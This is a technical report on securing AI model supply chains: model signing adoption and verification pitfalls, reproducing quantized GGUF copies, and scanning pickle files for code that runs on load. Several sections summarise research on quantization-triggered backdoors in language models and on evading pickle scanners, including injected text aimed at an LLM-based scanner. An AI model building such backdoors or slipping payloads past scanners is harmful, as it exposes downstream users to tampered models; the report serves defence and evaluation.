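Nvidia began signing the models it publishes on NGC in March 2025, before the standard was finished. On 4 April, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing software, which *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes as the project's first stable release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the signature format as a separate specification on 25 June. Version 1.1.1 of the software followed in October, but its package page still labels it "alpha".

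Adoption since then has been patchy.

| Organisation | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signs every model it publishes on NGC | Users have to check the signatures themselves |
| IBM | Signs Granite models through Sigstore | Calls the feature experimental |
| Google's Kaggle | Tried out automatic signing at upload | A prototype, as of July 2025 |
| Red Hat | Ships a tool that checks signatures before a model server starts | Covers only the servers that an operator has labelled |
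| KServe, open-source software for running models | Is considering signature checks during download | Still a proposal in July 2026 |

Nvidia signs models but leaves users to check the signatures themselves. NIM, its packaged software for running models, verifies checksums automatically, but Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. Users must look up the model's profile and version, download the model, signature and certificate in turn, and then run the verifier. Kliukovkin, writing in July 2026, likewise found that publishers had begun signing models, but checks at the point of use were still manual.

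The example in Nvidia's instructions is Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. Nvidia's signature shows that Nvidia published this copy, but a user who wants to know whether it matches Meta's original has to rely on Nvidia.

IBM gives users a complete command that includes the expected identity and provider, which is good practice. However, its page writes the identity in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command, so only one of the two will work if the verifier is case-sensitive.

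The Kaggle trial is perhaps the most promising idea, because it required no extra work from uploaders. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the site signed each model in the background under the uploader's account name and displayed the result. OpenSSF says there that it "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment with a prototype, so it is too early to count Kaggle as a hub that signs its models.

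Hugging Face matters most because of its size. In late 2025 it had no feature for signing the models it receives, as ralphbean noted in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, though the OMS developers planned to approach the company about one. Publishers can still upload a bundle as an ordinary file. Nobody appears to have published a count of the signed models there. Searching for bundles by file name would miss some, because IBM's instructions use `model.sig` and Nvidia's use `result.sigstore`.

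The document-search company should therefore expect most of its models to arrive unsigned. It can sign each model itself after approving it and set its servers to accept only models with that signature. This works whether or not Northfield or Fastquants signs its models. The company's signature doesn't show that the first download was genuine, but it does prevent an intruder who can edit the files and the stored list of digests from getting a changed model past the servers without the company's signing key.

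### When a valid signature misleads

The easiest mistake is to accept any valid signature. An attacker can put a backdoor in `rerank-base`, sign it with a personal Google account and get a technically valid bundle. Sigstore's *model_signing* guards against this by requiring the user to state whose signature to accept. But a hurried programmer may write a script that reads the identity from the bundle and passes it to the verifier, so the identity check always succeeds. Copying the identity from the model card is hardly better, because whoever uploaded the model also wrote the card. The company should get both the identity and the identity provider from Northfield by another route and store them with its own settings.

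Verifying the signer's identity may not be enough. Kliukovkin points out that someone who controls the storage can substitute an older model that Northfield signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different Northfield model, and either would pass verification. He recommends that the verifier also check the model's name and, where possible, its version. A company that has already chosen its version can solve the problem completely by pinning the model's digest.

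He also insists that a missing signature must stop the model from starting. An attacker who can't forge a signature can delete it, and a server that treats unsigned models as unverified, rather than rejecting them, will then load the attacker's file.

Verification should also catch unsigned files added to the model folder. Sigstore's program hashes the whole folder, so verification fails if a file has been added. A home-made script that checks only the listed files would miss it, just as `sha256sum` does. Publishers can also exclude files when signing, as Sigstore's documentation shows for a README. This is harmless for a README but not for a Python file or a chat template. The bundle lists the excluded files under `ignore_paths`, and somebody should read that list before approving the model.

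A publisher can also sign a model after someone has tampered with it. The best-known case involved ordinary software from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management tools. Attackers were inside the company's network by September 2019, and in early 2020 they inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update as usual and sent it to its customers, so the attackers didn't need the signing key. CoSAI nevertheless cites the incident as an example of a leaked signing key.

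Early signing narrows this gap for models. CoSAI recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication, so that a change between the two shows up as a different digest. Nvidia signs just before it publishes, after training, optimisation and packaging. Its signatures protect users against tampering on the hub, but they can't show whether someone altered the weights before signing.

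Finally, a publisher that users trust may release a harmful model, knowingly or not. Someone who converts models can also act dishonestly, and Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this person's signature on a backdoored copy is as valid as an honest converter's. The signature is useful only afterwards, when the company can use it to identify all files from the same signer and block them at once.

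### Where to put later attestations

A model gains attestations as it moves from one organisation to the next. Northfield might sign the reranker and add a build record. The company's security team then checks both and signs a summary of its findings, and its search team adds test results. A server can require both teams' signatures before it loads the model. The OMS developers broadly agree on this approach but haven't settled how the later attestations should relate to the original signature.

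People usually store attestations in the same folder as the model. Each attestation can have its own file, or new ones can be added to a single shared file. If Northfield's signature covers the shared file, every addition changes the file's digest and breaks the signature on the whole model.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Red Hat developer ralphbean argues that the model signature should not cover other attestations, and that everyone should sign their own separately. Otherwise, a company that copies a model into its internal registry would have to either keep every attestation the publisher's signature covers or discard that signature. He also wants to keep further information out of the OMS statement if another kind of attestation can hold it. By contrast, when the format came out in June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues planned to add details such as training data sources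 and hardware, and CoSAI suggests that it could also include a model card.

The argument for covering everything with one signature is that nobody could then remove an attestation unnoticed. ralphbean replies that users can require the attestations they care about. This works well for favourable attestations, since a server that requires a passed scan will refuse a model without one, but less well for warnings. If a second scan finds malicious code, an attacker could delete that report and leave the older pass in place. To prevent this, a company would have to require a recent pass, perhaps from the last 30 days.

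*Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) implemented the proposal in December 2025. The change would make the signing program skip files whose names mark them as signatures or attestations. It would not yet have solved the naming problem, because none of its patterns match `model.sigstore.jsonl`, the name Bean had recommended for the growing file. In April 2026 the developers put the change on hold until they had a more general plan for excluding files.

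SLSA also lists its storage convention as still to be decided. Until there is one, a company can keep attestations in a separate folder or database, filed under the model's root digest, so that adding new ones doesn't change the signed files.

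## Checking quantized copies against the signed original

Suppose Example Lab signs the original weights of chat-7b and the company verifies the signature. The document-search assistant still loads Fastquants' 4-bit copy, whose digest can't match the one the lab signed, so the signature doesn't cover the file the assistant runs. The company needs another way to check whether Fastquants started from the signed weights and did nothing but quantize them.

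### How quantization works

Q4_0, one of the simpler 4-bit formats in llama.cpp, divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores one scale for each block and a whole number from -8 to 7 for each weight, as Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* To run the model, the software multiplies each number by its block's scale. Each block takes 64 bytes at 16 bits per weight and 18 bytes after quantization.

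Here are four weights from such a block, with two possible scales:

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored with scale 0.100 | Restored with scale 0.102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| -0.32 | -3 | -0.300 | -0.306 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Newer formats called k-quants, which include Q4_K_M, group weights into superblocks of 256 and search for the scales that give the smallest error. In the example, the squared errors add up to 0.00210 with the first scale and 0.00206 with the second, so the search would choose the second scale, 0.102. When two scales are this close, a tiny difference in the computer's arithmetic can reverse the choice.

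The person converting the model can also supply an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. Errors in some weights then count for more than errors in others. If the first weight in the table counted ten times as much as the others, the search would return 0.100.

The finished file therefore depends on more than the original weights:

| Input | What it covers | Where an outsider might find it |
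|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually the converter's own 16-bit GGUF file, made from the maker's release | On the hub |
| Recipe | The format of each tensor (a table of weights), since Q4_K_M mixes several | In the finished file's header |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, if there is one | Sometimes beside the model |
| Software build | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | The release is sometimes on the model card |
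| Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | Text and settings that the converter copies into the GGUF file | In the finished file |

### What publishers record

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild exactly from recorded information. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferring Q4_K_M, and read its header and the model card.

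None of the 198 quantized copies recorded enough about how they were built to be checked against the signed original. This is due as much to the format as to the publishers' habits, because GGUF has no standard field for the compiler or its settings. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates.

The source material was much easier to find. The full-precision weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 repositories, or about 75%. This is an upper estimate because it counts public weights in the repository that the publisher names as the base model, and for a fine-tuned model those may be the parent's weights. By a stricter test, only 111 repositories included a full-precision GGUF file themselves.

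### Rebuilding the files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories, all by bartowski, a well-known converter of models. The files were 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B and three smaller Qwen3.5 models. Bartowski had published the 16-bit weights and importance matrices and named the llama.cpp releases, but had left two settings off the model cards.

One was the recipe. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had changed the format of 75 to 100 tensors from the standard mix that the label "Q4_K_M" suggests. The other was floating-point contraction, in which the processor multiplies and adds in one operation and rounds only once. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only after the subtraction gives 0.0088.

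| Information used | Files matched on x86 processors | Files matched on arm64 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published files | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

On x86, the recipe made the difference because an ordinary build of the newer llama.cpp release already leaves contraction off. On arm64, two of the three remaining failures came from blocks of zeros that the software stored with different codes but the same values. The third, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B, failed on both processors. Its older llama.cpp release tailors the program to the machine that builds it, and none of the six builds Liu and Tsai tried matched.

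The files were compared tensor by tensor because the conversion program writes a local file path into the header when it uses an importance matrix. A company that compares only whole-file digests could therefore see a mismatch even when every weight is the same.

The figure of 0 out of 198 means that nobody had recorded all the settings, but some of the files can still be reproduced. A tester can read the recipe from the finished file, guess the build and see whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai matched three of the files in their survey this way, and nobody knows how many of the others would match. But if the result doesn't match, the tester can't tell whether the cause is a wrong setting or tampering. In a pilot with another Qwen model, four honest rebuilds produced three different results, and none matched the published file.

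The importance matrix can't be guessed in this way. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same weights and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. The entries typically differed by about five parts in 100,000, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Whoever converts a model therefore needs to publish the matrix itself, with its digest.

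Turning off floating-point contraction would make future quantized files much easier to check. With it off, two different machines produced identical files in all four formats tested. The measured loss of quality was 0.06%, too small to distinguish from zero. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### A faithful copy that doesn't work

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 versions of models that can write code, all from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of these versions solved at most six of 164 programming tasks, although more precise versions of the same models worked.

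Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven quantized copies from the original weights, without an importance matrix, and every tensor matched. One of them matched only after the rebuild used an older choice of format for 32 tensors. The conversion itself had ruined the models, and nobody had corrupted the files. When asked for a function that returns the length of a text, one model wrote the function's first line and a description, then stopped.

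Adding an importance matrix raised three of the four failed versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero tasks solved to between 76 and 113, but the fourth still performed poorly. The smaller 1.5B model in the same family worked at the same four settings without a matrix, so a quantization method that works for one model may fail on another.

An earlier version of the study compared the broken files with another distributor's copies and concluded that the conversions were defective. However, the other copies were quantized with importance matrices, so the study was comparing two different quantization methods. Copies from different accounts may also not be independent. One of the broken files appeared on Hugging Face under three other names, with identical weights each time.

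Two community copies of another model had sound weights but no chat template, so Ollama fell back on a generic one. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. Patodiya's first screening test has 15 tasks, takes about 30 seconds per file and would have caught all of these failures. A company using models for something other than code would need its own version of the test.

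### Why a close match is not enough

A signature by Fastquants would show who made the 4-bit copy, but not that it came from Example Lab's weights. Liu and Tsai propose that converters also sign a list of all the inputs. Independent testers could then repeat the conversion and record the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

Without such a list, the company might rebuild the file as closely as it can and accept a copy that nearly matches. Untampered builds tend to differ only slightly. In a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a stored number by one step typically moves a weight about 20 times as far, so a statistical test can often distinguish such a change from a build difference.

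The test can miss more tampering when the tester doesn't know which builds are being compared. When Liu and Tsai compared two known builds with little natural difference between them, the test reliably caught changes to 0.02% of the weights. A tester who had to allow for five different pairs of builds could miss changes to almost 0.2%, or about 2 million weights in this model. Allowing for more builds would let even larger changes go undetected.

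These limits apply to one-step changes in random places, in one 4-bit format of one model, but an attacker would choose the places. In two of three trials, a small targeted edit changed the model's next word, and the statistical test didn't detect it. A company therefore shouldn't accept a copy just because it differs from the rebuild by less than 0.2%.

Checking a random sample of a quantized file is likely to miss a small change. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker has changed 100 of them, checking 1,000 at random has about a 0.4% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance requires checking roughly 800,000, and the tester still has to download the original weights for comparison. Only an exact match of the whole file rules out a change during quantization.

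### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Even a quantized copy that matches exactly can be unsafe if the original weights are not sound. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can publish full-precision weights that behave normally but misbehave once somebody converts them to GGUF, even if that person is honest. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B in Q4_K_M format, with a separately prepared model for each row.

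| What the researchers measured | Clean model, full precision | Attacker's model, full precision | Attacker's model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The attacker's full-precision model wrote safer code than the clean one, so it would have scored better in a security test run before quantization. The attack worked on all nine GGUF formats tested, and one model could target all nine at once.

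This is possible because quantization discards information. With a scale of 0.1, weights of 0.70 and 0.71 both become 7, so many different originals produce the same quantized file. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two such originals can behave differently. They also extended the attack to translation models. On synthetic military messages, their models never confused friend and foe at full precision, but reversed up to 85% of friend and foe labels after quantization.

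Rebuilding the quantized file doesn't detect this attack, because a correct conversion of the attacker's weights produces the same bad file every time. A company that quantizes the weights itself will also trigger the malicious behaviour. The attack may take some skill. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and didn't get a working backdoor, but this was only a preliminary attempt.

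Several defences try to remove the behaviour without knowing what it is. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization often works, but the right amount varies between models and too much makes the answers worse. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares the outputs of the quantized and original layers on harmless text, then stores a correction that the model applies as it runs. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the correction greatly reduced the bad behaviour, and a compact version needed about 3.2% more memory. ReQOR also handled one newer attack that largely defeated earlier defences.

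Both defences complicate checking. Noise changes the quantized file, so it no longer matches an ordinary rebuild, while ReQOR adds a second file that the company has to sign and track. With either defence, the company still needs to run behavioural tests on the exact file that will go into service, with the same software and settings.

### Four ways to get a quantized model

| Choice | Main cost | What it proves | What it leaves open |
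|---|---|---|---|
| Use the maker's quantized release | Little, if the maker offers a suitable format | With a valid signature, that the maker released this copy | Whether the conversion was faithful and the copy works |
| Quantize in-house and sign | Downloading the originals, converting and testing them | That the copy came from the signed weights | Whether the copy works |
| Rebuild somebody's copy and compare | The same, plus finding the converter's settings | With an exact match, that the copy is faithful | Whether the copy works, and the cause of any mismatch |
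| Accept a third party's copy | Extensive testing | Only what the tests cover | Whether the converter changed anything |

None of the four protects against an original that somebody has prepared to misbehave after quantization.

Using the model maker's own quantized release takes the least work, and the maker has a reason to check it. IBM's *gguf* project publicly and automatically converts the company's Granite models, along with embedding models and a reranker. It lists the llama.cpp release that worked for most of them, and every converted model must run in llama.cpp before release. The larger set of acceptance tests is private. Makers may also leave out formats that work badly. Copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B in Ollama's library failed at four quantization settings. Qwen offers its own GGUF files at only two of those settings, and Patodiya found that both work.

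If Example Lab offers only the original weights, the company can verify the lab's signature, convert them to a 16-bit GGUF file and quantize that with one command:

```
./llama-quantize chat-7b-f16.gguf chat-7b-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

An organization that quantizes a model itself should save the llama.cpp release, build settings, recipe and any importance matrix, because outsiders usually can't find these details. It should then test the result and sign the file with OMS, as it does its other approved models. The choice of format can substantially affect accuracy. In Kurt's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest 3-bit version cut the file size by 77%, but its score on school maths problems fell from 77.6% to 68.3%.

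Rebuilding Fastquants' copy takes at least as much work as quantizing in-house, and it leaves the company with its own file that it could use instead. Rebuilding makes most sense when Fastquants' copy has been in service for months and the company wants to know whether it was faithful, or when one tester can publish the result for many users. Eight-bit copies are often easier to compare because their simpler format usually needs no search for scales. In *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, localbench found that the 8-bit copies from four uploaders were identical, while their other copies varied in quality. An 8-bit chat-7b would be about 7.4 gigabytes.

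A company that accepts Fastquants' copy without rebuilding it has to rely on tests, and similar average scores are weak evidence that the copy matches the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. Singh also compared two 4-bit versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but on about 18% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong.

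The number of test questions needed depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the company will accept a difference of *m*, it needs about 8.6 × *d* / *m*² questions. This gives an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good models are within the margin, with at most a 5% risk of passing a pair that falls outside it. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, the company needs about 2,150 questions for a margin of two percentage points, or about 8,600 for a margin of one point. A small company is unlikely to have that many questions with known answers about its own documents, so doing its own quantization of chat-7b will probably be cheaper.

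## Scanning model files for code that runs on loading

The document-search company can now make its own 4-bit copy of chat-7b as a GGUF file, which stores the weights as plain data. But suppose Gatehouse publishes the prompt-injection classifier, `injection-check`, only as `pytorch_model.bin`, which contains a pickle. Opening a pickle runs a list of instructions, and a valid signature and matching digest don't show what those instructions do.

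### How a pickle file works

Python's *pickle*, the format's official documentation, warns users to load only data they trust.

The instructions in a pickle file run on a small virtual machine that keeps its working data on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. The complete file below has six instructions, which import Python's `len` function and call it on the word "hello" to get its length.

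| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL 'builtins len'` | Imports the function `len` | `len` |
| `MARK` | Puts down a marker | `len`, marker |
| `STRING 'hello'` | Adds the text | `len`, marker, `'hello'` |
| `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the marker into a bundle | `len`, `('hello',)` |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function on the bundle | `5` |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item | Empty |

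The program that loaded the file receives the number 5. The file contains the function's name but not its code, so Python looks up the name on the machine loading the file and imports what it finds. By default, a file can name any function on that machine. The documentation demonstrates this by using the same six instructions to call the function that runs operating-system commands, with a command that only prints a greeting.

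An engineer can safely read a pickle file's instructions with `pickletools`, which comes with Python. Real Python notes that the tool doesn't import or build the stored objects. The command `python -m pickle` also displays a file's contents, but it loads the file to do so.

Harmless model files also contain instructions to import and call functions. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a file saved with PyTorch, the main library for building models, is normally a ZIP archive. One folder holds the raw numbers, and a pickle called `data.pkl` records how to assemble them. For each tensor, the pickle imports a PyTorch function that builds tensors and calls it with the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers. Loading a classifier with 200 tensors involves about 200 such calls, so a reviewer learns very little from finding imports and calls in a file.

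A function's name doesn't always show whether a call to it is malicious. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses it to fetch a method of its detection layer, but an attacker can use it to fetch a dangerous function.

### How common pickle still is

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 10,023 Hugging Face repositories for pickle-based files. The repositories were created between July 2025 and June 2026, and each had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

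The 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 covered all popular repositories, including old ones, so the two figures don't show a fall of that size. They do suggest that most publishers of new models now choose other formats, but old models stay in use for years. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

Some pickle files are not needed to run a model. For example, the training tool in Transformers saves its settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`, which publishers of fine-tuned models often upload along with safetensors weights. A company can delete this file before approving the rest.

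### Five ways to deal with pickle

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse pickle | Accept only formats such as safetensors that hold no instructions | Some models have no such version |
| Restricted loading | Stop if the file asks for a function that is not on a short list | Refuses some honest models |
| List-based scanning | Read the file without running it and look up each function name | Ignores what the function is for |
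| Context analysis | Work out how the file would use each function | Slower, and depends on a second model's judgement |
| Loading in isolation | Run the file in a closed environment and record what it does | Sees only what happens during the test |

The first two prevent code from running, while the other three produce a verdict that somebody has to act on.

### Refusing pickle

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the rest of the file is numbers. The file contains no instructions to import or call functions. Kellas and colleagues report that independent auditors have examined the format and that people consider it secure.

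In Transformers, the argument `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if the repository has no safetensors file. Without this argument, the library may load a pickle file instead.

If a model comes only as a pickle file, someone has to open it once to convert it to safetensors. An engineer can do this with a restricted reader in a disposable container that has no network access or passwords, then compare the converted tensors with the originals one by one. As with a quantized copy, the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the company has to add its own.

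Safetensors files hold a model's weights but not its design, which the loading library has to supply. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing only weights shifts the trust problem elsewhere. The company already trusts the library that supplies a common design, but an unusual design may need Python files from the publisher's repository, and those files need their own inspection.

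### Restricted loading

Python lets a programmer replace the part of the pickle reader that looks up functions. The example in Python's documentation allows only five harmless types, such as `range` and `set`, and raises an error for anything else. It would reject the `len` file at the first instruction, before calling any function.

PyTorch has a larger list that includes the functions needed to rebuild ordinary weights. `torch.load` has used this list by default since version 2.6, through the setting `weights_only=True`. Plain collections of tensors still load, as mikaylagawarecki told developers in *BC-Breaking Change* before the switch, but files that contain a whole model object fail.

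Kellas and colleagues checked the 1,426 most popular pickle-only repositories they could analyse and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that PyTorch's restricted reader would block. They also tested the reader on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. It blocked every malicious model, but also 95 benign ones.

All 95 came from four libraries: flair (text), PyAnnote (audio) and two generations of YOLO (images). The 157 models from the other 12 libraries all loaded, including 76 from `sentence_transformers`, a common library for embedding models. Restricted loading may therefore cause no problems for a company that searches documents, but a company that analyses video with YOLO will have problems immediately.

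Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these refusals. It reads a library's source code, works out which functions that library's models should need, and permits only those. PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models and refused 51 harmless ones, of which 44 were YOLO models. It refused many of the YOLO files because they used two naming styles for the same functions. Creating the list of permitted functions took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a new list is needed only when the library's code changes.

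The restriction is easy to switch off. When PyTorch rejects a file, it displays an error message saying that `weights_only=False` will probably work but should be used only if the file comes from a trusted source. A programmer in a hurry may miss the warning. The maintainers of flair switched the restriction off inside their own loading function, so their users lost the protection without doing anything.

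A company can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on its servers to override such choices in any code that calls `torch.load`. It can use Bandit's *B614* check to flag unsafe uses of the function in its own software. If a needed model fails to load, PyTorch can list the functions it would block without running the file, and an engineer can permit them one at a time. The list may miss types that the file creates during loading.

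PyTorch's developers don't promise complete safety even with the restriction on. A file can still exhaust the machine's memory and may be able to corrupt it. A flaw in versions before 2.6 let a crafted file run code despite the restriction, so the company also has to keep PyTorch up to date. In theory, an attacker could combine functions on PyTorch's permitted list to do harm, but neither Kellas and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues know of anyone who has done so.

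### Scanning against lists of functions

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, including PickleScan and ModelScan. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of permitted functions, and PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

The main argument against denylists, made in Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, is that a complete one would have to name every dangerous function in practically every Python library. The firm showed the problem by uploading a malicious test file that the scanners on Hugging Face missed. In Kellas and colleagues' test, ModelScan failed to flag 9 of 84 malicious models. Five of the nine called functions that weren't on its list, and three would have fetched their harmful content only during loading.

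A scanner also has to find a pickle before it can read it. Model libraries accept many archive and compression formats, and a scanner that unpacks fewer of them will miss pickles that the library would run. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 22 ways in which five major libraries load pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, of which the best scanner missed 89%. They reported the gaps to the vendors, so current versions may do better.

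Attackers, or at least people testing attack methods, had already used such gaps. In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reports that the files were damaged and probably used an unexpected type of compression. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so code near the start runs even if the loader later stops with an error. Hugging Face removed the models, and PickleScan's handling of broken files improved.

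A scanner's failure to read a file is therefore itself a warning. *Beyond F1*, an eBay benchmark (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), measured how often this happens. Its test set has 145 groups of artificial pickle and PyTorch files: 70 malicious, 65 harmless, and 10 deliberately broken and left unlabelled. Renamed copies of a file counted as one case. The table covers the 135 labelled cases.

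| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Harmless: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan gave a verdict on only 67 of the 135 cases. All 67 verdicts were correct, so an accuracy figure that left out the undecided cases would be 100%. A company that let the 68 undecided files through would admit 48 of the 70 malicious files. Blocking them would keep out every malicious file but hold 20 harmless ones for manual review. The 60-second time limit probably didn't cause the undecided results, since 95% of ModelScan's runs ended within 16.3 seconds.

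ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious cases, but it raised an alarm on 130 of 135 files. Fickling raised one on all 110 files that it judged. A program that flagged every file would also have caught every malicious case, so these detection rates alone are weak evidence of how well either tool tells malicious files from harmless ones. Both tools also flagged the 48 malicious cases that ModelScan left undecided. This makes them useful as a fallback, but they flag too many files to be useful as a second opinion on harmless ones.

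Lan and colleagues partly defend the warnings. The harmless files contained custom instructions of a kind that could run code, and a company that wants to ban all such files would consider the warnings correct. The tools flagged these files because they could be dangerous, but the benchmark counted a warning as correct only if the file actually was.

Ordinary antivirus software is a poor substitute for any of these tools. For *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) collected 79 malicious and 648 harmless pickle files from Hugging Face. ClamAV, a general antivirus scanner, caught 3.8% of the malicious files. Looking up the files' digests on VirusTotal, which pools results from dozens of antivirus products, identified 7.7% of them.

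### Analysing how a file uses its functions

Qin and colleagues' scanner, also called DITTO, tries to distinguish harmless uses of `getattr` from malicious ones. It calls PyTorch's normal loading function to find the pickle in the file, then takes over before the pickle's instructions run. DITTO carries out the routine instructions, but when one would import or call a function that isn't on PyTorch's safe list, it records the step and continues with a placeholder instead of a real result. For the example file, it would record the import of `len` and the call on "hello" without making the call.

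DITTO then discards steps unconnected to the suspicious functions, which cuts the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. A language model reads the remainder and decides whether the calls only rebuild a model. In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file passing hidden code to a function that runs it.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. In each of three runs, it caught all 92 malicious models, and it raised an average of seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless models it could read. ModelScan wrongly flagged 4.9%, but it missed seven malicious models and failed to scan 218 files. DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the others.

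DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses, which is DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, all of them simple demonstrations that do no real damage, such as printing a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. A company that switches to another language model therefore has to repeat the test. In 7 of the default model's 20 false alarms across the three runs, its explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious".

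An attacker can also write text into the file for the language model to read, such as a claim that the next steps are standard. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can try hundreds. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test set, so an outside test on files they have not seen would be more informative than another of their own tests.

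SafePickle, the scanner that Ohayon and colleagues built, is faster and cruder. It calculates the percentage of a file's instructions that are of each type and passes those percentages to a small classifier. The `len` file has six different instructions, so each makes up 16.7%. A file that called any other function on one piece of text would have the same percentages, even if the function ran the text as a command. The method relies on malicious files having a different mix of instructions from safe ones, which they often do.

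On files set aside from the researchers' own collection, the best version of SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones, taking under a millisecond per file. Its headline F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 90%. The published percentages are consistent with a test on only 16 malicious files. The 90% appears to be an average of separate scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas the existing scanners' scores are for malicious files only. By that measure, SafePickle would score about 82%, still well ahead of the best existing tool, Fickling, at 63%.

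The classifier did less well on unfamiliar models. When trained on the researchers' own collection and tested on the models from the PickleBall study, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 61% of the harmless ones. It caught all nine repackaged files that the researchers recreated from Liu and colleagues' work.

### Loading a file in isolation and watching it

The remaining approach is to load the file in a closed environment and see what it does. MOAT, a method by Digregorio and colleagues, records system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. Loading a model normally involves very few kinds of request. The researchers loaded about 1,600 harmless models, checked each new kind of action by hand and compiled a list of 27 permitted entries for three major libraries. Any other action, such as connecting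 to a server while opening a local file, counts as suspicious.

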